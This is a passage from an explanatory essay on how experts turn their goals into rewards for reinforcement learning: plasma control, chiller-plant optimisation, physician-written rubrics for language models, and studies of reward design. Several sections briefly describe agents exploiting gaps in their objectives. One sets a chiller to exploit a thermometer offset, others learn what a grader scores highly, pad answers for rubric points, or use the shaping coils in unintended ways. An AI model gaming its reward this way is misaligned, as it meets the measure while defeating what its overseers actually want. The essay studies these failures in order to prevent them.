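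These rules made the agent avoid the limits in training, but they do not guarantee that it will stay within them on the real machine. The team therefore advises laboratories whose tokamaks cannot tolerate a sudden loss of plasma to keep a simpler controller or an automatic cut-out ready.

Other requirements came from experience with the equipment. When the current in a coil passes through zero and the controller requests too little voltage, the power supply can stick at zero. The team found this hard to simulate, so they rewarded the agent for keeping the currents away from zero. The agent learned to request a higher voltage so that the current crossed zero quickly.

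The agent also used the shaping coils to do some of the work of the ohmic coils, which drive the plasma's current. This put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. Conventional controllers usually keep the two jobs strictly separate, so their designers do not need to state that separation as a goal. The agent mixed them because it had no reward for keeping the currents in the two ohmic coils similar, and the team added one for later experiments.

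Felici's table of possible reward terms has 18 entries, including the plasma's current, its height relative to its width, and the distance from each X-point to its target. He reports that the team needed some trial and error to find one reward function that worked for most cases.

Degrave and colleagues recommend specifying as little as possible so that the agent can find its own solution. When they gave it targets only for position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability of a stretched plasma. In another experiment, they rewarded the agent for keeping two separate plasmas in place at once while raising their currents, without specifying their shapes. It held both for the full 0.2 seconds of the test. Specifying little works well when the omitted details don't matter, but an important one can be left out, as happened with the ohmic coils.

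### How a stricter score changed the accuracy

Tracey and colleagues kept the physicists' targets but changed how quickly the score falls as the error grows. They call this reward shaping, although they altered the main reward instead of adding extra rewards to guide learning. For the plasma's outline, they lowered the error that counts as "good" from 0.5 cm to 0 and the error that counts as "bad" from 5 cm to 2.5 cm.

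| Error in the outline | Original score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Under the original score, an agent gains nothing by reducing an error below 0.5 cm. In a simulated task of only holding a plasma steady, the stricter score reduced the average error from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. Starting with a loose score and gradually tightening it produced no clear improvement (0.49 cm). The researchers suspect that the agent had trouble predicting its future rewards while the reward function kept changing.

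The stricter score did badly on a harder task, in which the agent had to create two X-points and bring them together. Using a strict score for the X-points from the start raised the average X-point error from 0.67 cm to 1.20 cm and the outline error from 1.1 cm to 4.5 cm. An agent that put the second X-point in the wrong place received almost no reward, and a small improvement earned it hardly any more, so it had little to learn from.

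Training with the original score first and the stricter one afterwards gave the best X-point accuracy, 0.29 cm. Extra training with the original score reached only 0.54 cm, so the improvement did not come from longer training alone. The errors in current and outline were slightly larger than with extra training on the original score, but these differences were not statistically significant.

The results on TCV were less clear. For the steady plasma, the agent with the stricter score had an error of 0.86 cm, compared with 0.70 cm for one with the original score and the same updated software. In simulation, the stricter agent had the smaller error, 0.18 cm compared with 0.35 cm. The researchers suggest that the real plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter agent performed worse under that condition.

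For the two X-points, the error on TCV fell from 3.66 cm in an earlier experiment to 1.74 cm, a reduction of about 52%, though the paper gives 59.7%. The agent then lost control, and the plasma collapsed 0.58 seconds after the agent had taken over. The 1.74 cm error covers only the period before that. Each comparison uses one experiment per agent, so neither result is strong evidence of how a stricter score would usually perform on the machine.

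Engineers can sometimes correct an agent's errors without changing its reward. Earlier agents had held the plasma current slightly off its target for long periods. Tracey and colleagues greatly reduced this error in simulation by giving the agent the average past error as an extra input.

More recent work applies the approach to other parts of an experiment and to other machines. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Swiss Plasma Center and other institutions, studies how to shut a plasma down safely. The researchers trained a model on 311 past experiments, only five of them in the high-performance range relevant to a reactor. They then used reinforcement learning to design shutdowns with a high probability of avoiding several known instability limits. Experiments on TCV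 showed statistically significant improvements in the current and energy when the plasma ended.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a simulator to train an agent for DIII-D, an American tokamak. Two papers from August 2026 cover the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) is about controlling the plasma's vertical position, and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) is about controlling its wider magnetic arrangement.

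### Using less energy without switching off the cooling

Many large buildings cool their air with water from a chiller plant, where refrigeration machines (chillers) cool the water and towers outside release the heat. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called BCOOLER for two such plants. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that provides building management systems. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

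The agent's reward is minus the energy the plant uses in each five-minute step. By itself this would be a bad goal, because a plant uses the least energy when everything is off. The reward doesn't include cooling people or protecting equipment, so the limits have to cover both.

Engineers, Trane and the facility managers agreed on 59 limits for the agent's settings and 24 for the resulting measurements, such as water temperatures. Every five minutes, the agent chooses its settings in four steps:

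1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings that obey the first group of limits. The settings include the number of pumps and the temperature of the chilled water.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the 24 limited measurements over the next 15 minutes.
3. The agent discards any combination that it expects to break a measurement limit. It leaves a wider margin when the networks disagree.
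4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with an allowance for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tries another promising combination to learn more.

The agent can guarantee that its settings obey the first group of limits, but it can only predict whether the measurements will obey the second. Small violations of the second group were acceptable, so Luo and colleagues considered penalties, but they found it very hard to elicit specific values for them. The filter makes it unnecessary to specify how many kilowatt-hours one degree of overheating is worth.

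### Limits that nobody had recorded

Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a limit. Listing every limit in advance, in mathematical form, was much harder, and they had never needed to do it. One temperature limit contained two minimums, a maximum and a fraction, and depended on six other values. Some of these were sensor readings, and others were values the managers had chosen and might change.

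Some limits in the first list conflicted. At some steps no combination of settings satisfied every limit, so the agent made no recommendation. The engineers traced the conflicting limits and worked out with Trane and the managers which ones were necessary.

The engineers found other mistakes by regularly comparing the agent's decisions with those of the old controller, which followed the Sequence of Operations, a set of hand-written rules based on experience and basic physics. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that the agent would also have chosen if the written limits had allowed it. The engineers worked with Trane to relax those limits. Some measurement limits were so tight that both the agent and the old controller broke them.

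Festor and colleagues counted such departures from the written rules as unsafe in their sepsis work. The engineers at the cooling plant could ask the people responsible for it whether the rule or the practice was wrong, and change the rule during the same project.

This comparison works best for limits that are too strict, because they stop the agent from doing something ordinary. A missing limit doesn't stop anything, so someone has to notice that the agent is doing harm or is about to. Either the engineers or Trane could switch the agent off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, even if they could not yet name the rule it was breaking.

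Some operating practices were hard to fit into the agent's short planning period. A chiller should not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so before turning one off, the agent would have to know that the others could meet demand for that long. The engineers instead chose the number of chillers with a separate rule based on expert knowledge and past data. The staff also balanced the use of the chillers over several weeks. The engineers did not let the agent control the order in which the chillers ran, because the effects of that order were so slow.

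A recorded limit can also depend on an unreliable sensor. In one case, the water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). The thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that measured 43°F in the pipe. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and still met the limit as measured in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is one only if the pipe's thermometer was right. If the chiller's was right, the water was 2°F too warm. The agent could not tell from its instructions which thermometer to trust.

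Experts also helped to check what the agent had learned. They knew, for example, that running too many chillers wastes energy when a building needs little cooling. In the plant's data, two chillers used more energy than one at a low load but less at a high load. The engineers turned a few dozen such relationships into tests and found that an early model's predictions of energy use did not depend on the agent's actions. The model's ordinary prediction error had looked fine because the old controller rarely varied many of its settings, so the model could predict the recorded energy use well without using them much. The tests became the main basis for deciding whether to use a new model.

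### The savings at the two sites

In three-month trials, the agent used about 9% less energy than the old controller at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. The two controllers usually alternated daily, and the engineers excluded the first two hours after each switch. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, so that mild weather would not favor either controller.

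Trane had tuned the old controller before the trials, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary site. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the agent saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, because equipment near full capacity left it few choices. Annual savings could be lower in a hot climate. The engineers also changed the software during the trials and could not measure how much each change contributed to the savings.

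Luo and colleagues say the agent kept the occupants comfortable by respecting the managers' limits. The evidence for comfort is therefore that the agent met those limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. A survey of people in the flats and the clinic would have checked this more directly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still relies on these two sites as evidence that reinforcement learning works in commercial cooling. It describes the work there as live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues built on an earlier system for Google's data centres, but the survey does not count that system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

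### When experts' targets can go almost straight into the reward

The table compares these two tasks with sepsis treatment on four conditions that made the goals easier to use.

| Condition | Plasma on TCV | Building cooling | Sepsis treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is a quantity that experts already measure | Current, position and shape | Energy use and water temperature | Survival, but doctors dispute the short-term targets |
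| Results come soon after an action | Often within milliseconds | Mostly within 15 minutes | Up to 90 days for the main goal |
| The agent can make mistakes safely | In a simulator, then on a research machine | On the live plant, with the old controller ready to take over | Only past records for training |
| Someone can settle a disagreement about the goal | The physicists running the experiment | The facility managers | Doctors, whose practice varies widely |

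Discounting also does little harm when results come fast. Degrave and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, applied 10,000 times a second, reduces a reward 0.07 seconds away to a thousandth of its value, but the effects of a bad voltage often appear within milliseconds.

A simulator can contain much of the experts' knowledge, which then doesn't have to go into the reward. The plasma simulator calculates how the coils, the plasma and the magnetic field affect one another, so the physicists only had to specify the results they wanted. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, which is one reason they needed so many limits, tests and conversations. For safety, control returned to the old system if the agent found no permitted action or broke a limit by more than the tolerable amount, and an operator had to flip a switch before the agent could take over again.

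The last condition depends partly on who takes part. A physicist who chooses a plasma shape for an experiment affects few other people, but a facility manager sets temperatures for shoppers, residents and patients, who may want different things. The goal was easier to state because the managers had already decided whose preferences to follow, or at least had the authority to decide.

Even when all four conditions are met, the experts' list is specific to one plant. The engineers did the checks at the second cooling site much faster because they had a checklist of data faults from the first, but some limits depended on values a particular manager had picked. Luo and colleagues say that large-scale use will require moving to new facilities without significant engineering, modelling and problem definition at each one.

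## Language models in medicine and finance, where experts write the marking criteria

The physicists at TCV and the managers of the cooling plants had instruments that measured what they wanted, but no instrument measures whether a chatbot has given a worried parent good advice. A doctor can judge the answer, but training a language model takes far more judgements than doctors have time to make. Doctors can instead write down what they would look for, and another language model, the *grader*, can mark the answers against that list. Researchers call such a list of weighted criteria a *rubric*.

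### From four criteria to one number

When engineers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the agent. The state is the question plus the text written so far, an action is the next word or part of a word, and a finished answer is a trajectory. Pan, Liang and Lin explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that a reward that comes only with the finished answer makes it difficult to assign credit. The sepsis agent had the same difficulty.

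Suppose a parent writes that her three-year-old has a high fever and a stiff neck, and asks whether she can give ibuprofen and wait until morning. A doctor might write four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get emergency care now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that these symptoms can mean meningitis | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs, such as a rash or unusual sleepiness | +5 | No | Yes |
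| Says it is safe to wait until morning | −8 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 15 | 2 |

An answer can earn at most 20 points, so A scores 15/20 = 0.75 and B scores 2/20 = 0.10. Without the negative criterion, B would have scored 0.50.

The points still contain a mistake. A blank answer scores 0, so B, which may keep a very sick child at home, ranks above it. Knox and colleagues' comparison of a crash with a parked car applies here too. If the doctor changes −8 to −15, B scores −0.25 and ranks below the blank answer.

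Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a slightly different formula:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Negative weights could push a score above 1. The four weights above add up to 12, so A would score 15/12 = 1.25. The researchers therefore reverse the negative criteria, so that an answer earns points for *not* saying it is safe to wait.

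In training, the agent writes 16 answers to the same question and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then calculates

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Reversing a criterion adds a constant to every score and rescales them all, so the advantages stay the same.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, but it hides how the grader weighed the criteria against each other. With fixed weights, a doctor can at least see why an answer lost points.

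### What 262 physicians wrote for HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions, in May 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations were synthetic and others came from people trying to make models fail. The imagined users include patients and clinicians.

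The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), these cover things such as including necessary facts and avoiding technical jargon. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades each answer by deciding whether it meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

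To check the grader, OpenAI also had physicians mark answers by hand. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these marks, from 186 of the physicians. The marks cover only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations, so they don't directly measure how well physicians would agree on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

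OpenAI found that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that the grader agreed with physicians within the same range. Borgohain and Mariathas counted different marks from physicians in 22.5% of cases. However, the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who ticked boxes at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another therefore meets only a modest standard.

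OpenAI also scored answers that physicians wrote themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that unaided physicians scored lowest in the first comparison. Physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025, OpenAI's newer models outscored the physicians. So physicians as a group wrote criteria that their own answers often failed to meet, perhaps because busy doctors write short replies that leave out much of what a colleague would list.

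The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, revised 22 September). OpenAI adjusts them for answer length.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes that the best models' scores on HealthBench are approaching a "noise ceiling", beyond which differences in score mean little. A ceiling near 58 out of 100 would suggest that many of the points these models miss depend on criteria that doctors would dispute or that the grader marks unreliably.

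OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional because gains on it have better predicted gains on other tests that OpenAI runs internally. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the test as 525 cases in which a model has to answer a clinician. At least three physicians judged every case over three rounds of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

### Whether doctors have to write the criteria

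Gunjal and colleagues built a medical training set with more than 150,000 criteria, about three times as many as physicians wrote for HealthBench. A language model wrote all of them, using each question and a reference answer that stood in for a doctor's guidance.

To find out how much this substitution hurts performance, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. They then tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria.

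| How the model learned | Score |
|---|---|
| By copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| From one overall mark, without criteria | 23.9% |
| From one overall mark, based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| From criteria a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| From criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| From criteria a model wrote with reference answers | 35.9% |

The last two results are too close to say which is better. In another of the paper's comparisons, what appears to be the same set-up as the last row scored 37.2%, so a difference of one point may be chance. A gap of 0.3 points is therefore also too small to support the paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method clearly beats marking against a reference answer.

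Access to a reference answer made a larger difference, of 3.9 points. This suggests that doctors can write or approve good answers, which is ordinary work for them, and leave a model to turn those answers into criteria. But a more capable model may need less help. Criteria that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, almost as high as the score with the physicians' criteria.

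Marking criteria have to fit the question, whoever writes them. A single list used for every question, with items such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

GPT-4o mini marked the answers both in training and in the main tests, so some of the agents' gains may come from learning what that grader tends to score highly rather than from giving better medical answers. The researchers also trained agents on science questions and tested them on a multiple-choice exam, where a grader's scoring tendencies matter much less. On that exam, the best rubric method beat direct marking by 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

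Models seem to have the most trouble writing the negative criteria, which Gunjal and colleagues call *pitfalls*. Leaving the pitfalls out did not change the score. The researchers suspect that they were too vague, because writing a good one requires knowing which mistakes are common or dangerous, which often takes a human expert.

The paper's own example suggests a simpler problem, a weight with the wrong sign. In the example, a patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and the usual formula gives a full correction of 780 units of bicarbonate. The reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric's pitfall criterion describes an answer that does not mention this risk, so its weight of −1 fits the wording. But the experiments with fixed weights counted every pitfall as +0.9, on the assumption that it described something good. A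 grader that took this criterion literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. Even someone without medical training could have caught the error by reading the criterion next to its weight.

### An expert rubric for search queries at an investment company

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tried to make better use of a small amount of expert time. They work at Vanguard, an investment company, where searching well requires specialist knowledge of regulations and in-house terms. Their agent rewrites a user's question as a search query. A fixed search system then finds passages, and a fixed language model answers from them.

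Experts graded about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites. They gave each pair 0, 1 or 2 for whether the passages answered the question, then explained why. The team turned the explanations into four criteria, with weights that came from the experts:

- The query keeps the user's meaning (0.35).
- It names the key people, places, dates or terms (0.25).
- It is specific enough to find the right passages (0.25).
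- It is a single clean line (0.15).

A grader model marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2. A query with marks of 2, 1, 1 and 2 scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. The team combined this score with an automatic measure of how high the passages containing the answer ranked. The rubric received 15%, 30% or 45% of the total weight.

This kind of partial credit matters because the training algorithm compares the scores of eight rewrites of the same question. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. When each rewrite has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The scores differed in about 44% of groups with the rubric, compared with 6.5% with a reward that recorded only hits and misses.

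The paper presents this mainly as a problem with hard questions, but all eight rewrites failed in only about 18% of groups. If both figures describe similar groups, all eight succeeded in roughly three-quarters of them, leaving little to learn.

| Method | Searches with the answer in the top three passages |
|---|---|
| Original question, without rewriting | 71.9% |
| Rewriting by a model without training | 67.9% |
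| Training on hits and misses | 68.0% |
| Training on the graded search measure | 71.9% |
| Training on the graded measure and the rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

The reported improvement of up to 6% is the six-percentage-point gap between training with the rubric and training on hits and misses. Compared with leaving the question unchanged, the gain is about two points, and only 0.6 for the top ten passages. The results come from single training runs, but all three rubric weights gave almost the same result, so the gain doesn't depend on a lucky choice of weight.

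The experiment provides little evidence about financial expertise, because the team tested the agent on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, and used general criteria that an engineer could probably have written. They also did not compare the experts' rubric with one written by a model. Bansal and colleagues advise against using such an agent in finance without testing it there first, because any blind spot among a few experts would affect every search.

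### When doctors disagree about the same answer

If two physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, no reward can match both judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas found that looking for careless physicians would do little to reduce such disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, and removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

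Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence was unsettled and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Doctors can perhaps agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is unsettled, but if the patient's age is missing, each may imagine a different patient.

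These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fuller case descriptions would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Some of it may come from doctors who would mark the same case differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. They propose measuring this in HealthBench by showing doctors the same case twice, and also collecting more marks per case. In 94% of cases there were only two marks, so most disagreements were between one doctor and another.

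They also recommend keeping the split instead of declaring one side right. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell how urgently a patient needs care, separates cases on which physicians agree from ambiguous ones. For the ambiguous cases, it checks whether a model's uncertainty resembles the physicians'.

An engineer could do something similar with a reward by giving two-thirds of the points when two of three doctors consider a criterion met. This is reasonable if both opinions are defensible. But if the third doctor noticed a drug interaction that the others missed, the average would reward a mistake, so someone should ask the doctors for their reasons before averaging their judgments.

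### Long answers and other ways to collect points

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. To offset this, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The deduction on HealthBench Professional is 1.47 points.

Adjusting for length can change which model ranks higher. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 on HealthBench and GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9, but Terra's answers averaged 2,285 characters and Astra's 1,760. After the adjustment, Terra scored 57.0 and Astra 58.3. Astra ranks higher at any deduction above about 1.7 points per 500 characters, so someone has to decide how many points to deduct for the extra time a longer answer takes to read.

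The length deduction discourages padding more than it discourages long lists. With 11 positive criteria of equal weight, each would be worth about 9 points. A model could add 1,000 characters to meet one more criterion, lose 6 points for length and still gain about 3. Its score would rise even if the extra paragraph made the answer worse by pushing "go to hospital now" off the parent's screen.

Adding up points also lets an answer make up for a serious omission with many small merits. *ClinConsensus* lists 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10, a threshold physicians helped to set. This stops a model from earning credit for a few easy points, but an answer could still pass without meeting the most important criterion. A doctor could prevent that by making the criterion a constraint, so that an answer that fails it scores zero.

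Some qualities can be checked without a grader's opinion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes research in which combining rubrics with automatically checked answers worked better than using either alone. It also reports rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct result. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, a test in which a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the patient's electronic record, while a rubric covers its reasoning and notes.

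Bansal and colleagues checked for reward hacking by having two other language models mark the final answers without seeing the rubric. Average quality rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 when the training reward included the rubric. The agent had therefore learned more than how to score well with its own grader, though the improvement was small and no person marked the answers.

### Criteria that change while people are marking

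Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied developers marking the output of language models and found that the developers kept revising their criteria. Reading the output helped them work out what they wanted. The researchers call this *criteria drift* and compare it to how teachers adjust a marking scheme after seeing their students' common errors.

A doctor might start with the criterion "mentions the side effects", then read an answer that lists thirty of them and change the criterion to "mentions the side effects that need urgent attention". *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) recorded how people revised their criteria in a tool called EvalAssist. The most common change, at 37%, was making a criterion more specific.

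Drift makes marks inconsistent even when the marker is careful. The doctor passed long lists on Monday and failed them on Tuesday, so no single criterion fits both days. She can fix this by marking Monday's answers again. Shankar and colleagues also suggest marking each criterion separately and taking a majority vote among several markers, since their participants' marks were not always consistent.

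Revising criteria does not always improve them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether people who change their criteria have learned something about their goals or are only reacting to the answers in front of them. Even experts who had written criteria based on their field could change their minds about what was important after reading a model's output. For example, a marker who sees only polite answers may stop thinking of politeness as something to require.

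*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) makes more use of the output. Its system, Attune, derives criteria from what answers with the same score have in common and how they differ from answers with other scores. These criteria have to account for every answer, including unusual ones, which gets harder as the answers become more varied.

Shankar and colleagues warn that any change to the model can make the criteria drift, and reinforcement learning changes the model at every step. Criteria that a doctor wrote after reading the agent's early answers may therefore miss the faults of its later ones. Bansal and colleagues suggest having experts grade new examples from time to time, which would help catch the missed faults.

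### Specialist and generalist annotators

In September 2025, the AI company xAI moved from using generalists to using specialists as tutors, who write and mark examples for its models. "Generalist" here means someone without special training in the subject, rather than someone who carries knowledge between doctors and engineers. This was one company's spending decision, and it is not evidence about which group produces better models.

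*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* compares the criteria that domain experts, lay users and language models write. Lay users paid more attention to clarity, format and tone and less to technical correctness. The paper recommends asking experts for criteria before they see any output, and collecting lay users' criteria while they try the system, which takes little extra work if a trial is already planned.

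The study compared the experts' and lay users' criteria but did not train a model on each. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on different rubrics, but those came from physicians and language models. So neither study measured how much worse a model would perform if lay people rather than experts wrote its rubric.

A doctor would know to include meningitis in the marking criteria for the child with a stiff neck. A parent trying out the system might notice that the advice to go to hospital doesn't come until the fourth paragraph of the answer.

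## Experiments on how well people state objectives

In most of the cases so far, nobody knew the right objective in advance, so it is hard to say how often people wrote the wrong one. Researchers can measure this by giving people a small task with a known answer, and they have done so with reinforcement learning researchers and members of the public. In related experiments, they have asked people to list what matters in a decision of their own and then checked what the list left out.

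### Four numbers for a hungry agent

Most engineers write reward functions by trial and error. They write a formula, train an agent, change a number when the agent does something they dislike, and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function this way. The driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had all done the same.

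Booth and colleagues gave 30 people the same small task. An agent moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. Each run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

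The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer gives 1 point for each step when the agent is not hungry and 0 for every other step. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, talked aloud as they worked, and could earn a bonus if their agent was among the ten best.

Booth and colleagues called the participants experts because each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. All but one were students: 17 doctoral, five research master's and seven advanced undergraduates.

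The researchers then computed the best policy under each participant's reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy under the correct reward. A reward passed only if it worked for every placement of the food and water. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) failed. Most of the failures were hard to notice, because 25 of the 30 rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 worked when they were as far apart as possible.

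### Why sensible-looking points keep the agent at the water

The table compares the correct answer with the numbers that one participant submitted.

| Agent's condition | Correct answer | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. This is a reasonable ranking of single moments, but the agent maximises total reward over the whole run.

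Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller grid. An agent that goes for food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty. It then walks nine steps to the water, hungry and thirsty, and nine steps back, hungry only. Ignoring the drink itself, the round trip takes 28 steps and earns

10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 points

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry but never thirsty. In 28 steps it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points without ever eating, more than twice what the round trip earns in the same time. Even this comparison favors the agent that eats, because 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹) it would get thirsty again before it got back to the food. Under the correct answer, the round trip earns 10 points and staying at the water earns 0.

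Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose reward values by judging how good each condition was. The researchers consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would be in each condition.

One participant who did consider total reward warned that a positive reward for "hungry, not thirsty" would keep the agent at the water, especially alongside a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty. Yet this participant's final reward gave 0.5 for "hungry, not thirsty", 1 for neither and −0.05 for both. With food and water three steps apart, a round trip earns about 11.4 points and staying at the water earns 8, so the agent eats. At nine steps apart, the round trip earns 14.05 and staying earns 14, so the risk of thirst on the way back is enough to make staying the better choice. The participant apparently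 did not calculate the totals for the longer distance.

### Rewards that work with only one algorithm

How well a correct reward works can still depend on the algorithm that learns from it. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. The researchers retrained agents with every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One participant had tried a reward that kept an agent fed for 138,092 steps over 5,000 training runs. The reward this person submitted, which used much larger values, kept an agent fed for 1,031 steps with the same algorithm.

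Booth and colleagues say these 15 people overfitted their rewards to their own algorithms or settings. But an earlier reward counted as better than the final one if the difference was at least 20,000 steps over 5,000 runs with any of three algorithms. That is an average of only four of the 200 steps in each run. The researchers also left the participants' own algorithms out of this test. It therefore shows that many final rewards did worse elsewhere than rewards the participants had already tried, but not that they suited the participants' own settings especially well.

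Booth and colleagues got better evidence from a larger experiment without participants. They trained agents with 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.07 with the original, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience alters the policy, gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared four algorithms using 107 rewards written by participants, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

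An engineer who switches algorithms after an expert has approved the reward may therefore have to change the reward values, and the expert's approval would not cover the new ones. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. An expert could then approve the first version, and the engineer could adjust the second without changing the approved task.

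Reward shaping gives an agent extra help, which is sometimes unnecessary. Almost all participants (97%) used some form of it, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for not being hungry. With two of the four algorithms, the plain reward did better than any other reward tested.

### Goals and rewards written by the public

If people with training make these mistakes, it may help to let everyone else state a goal in words instead of numbers. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether it does. In the study, a goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, and a reward is a table of scores, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase.

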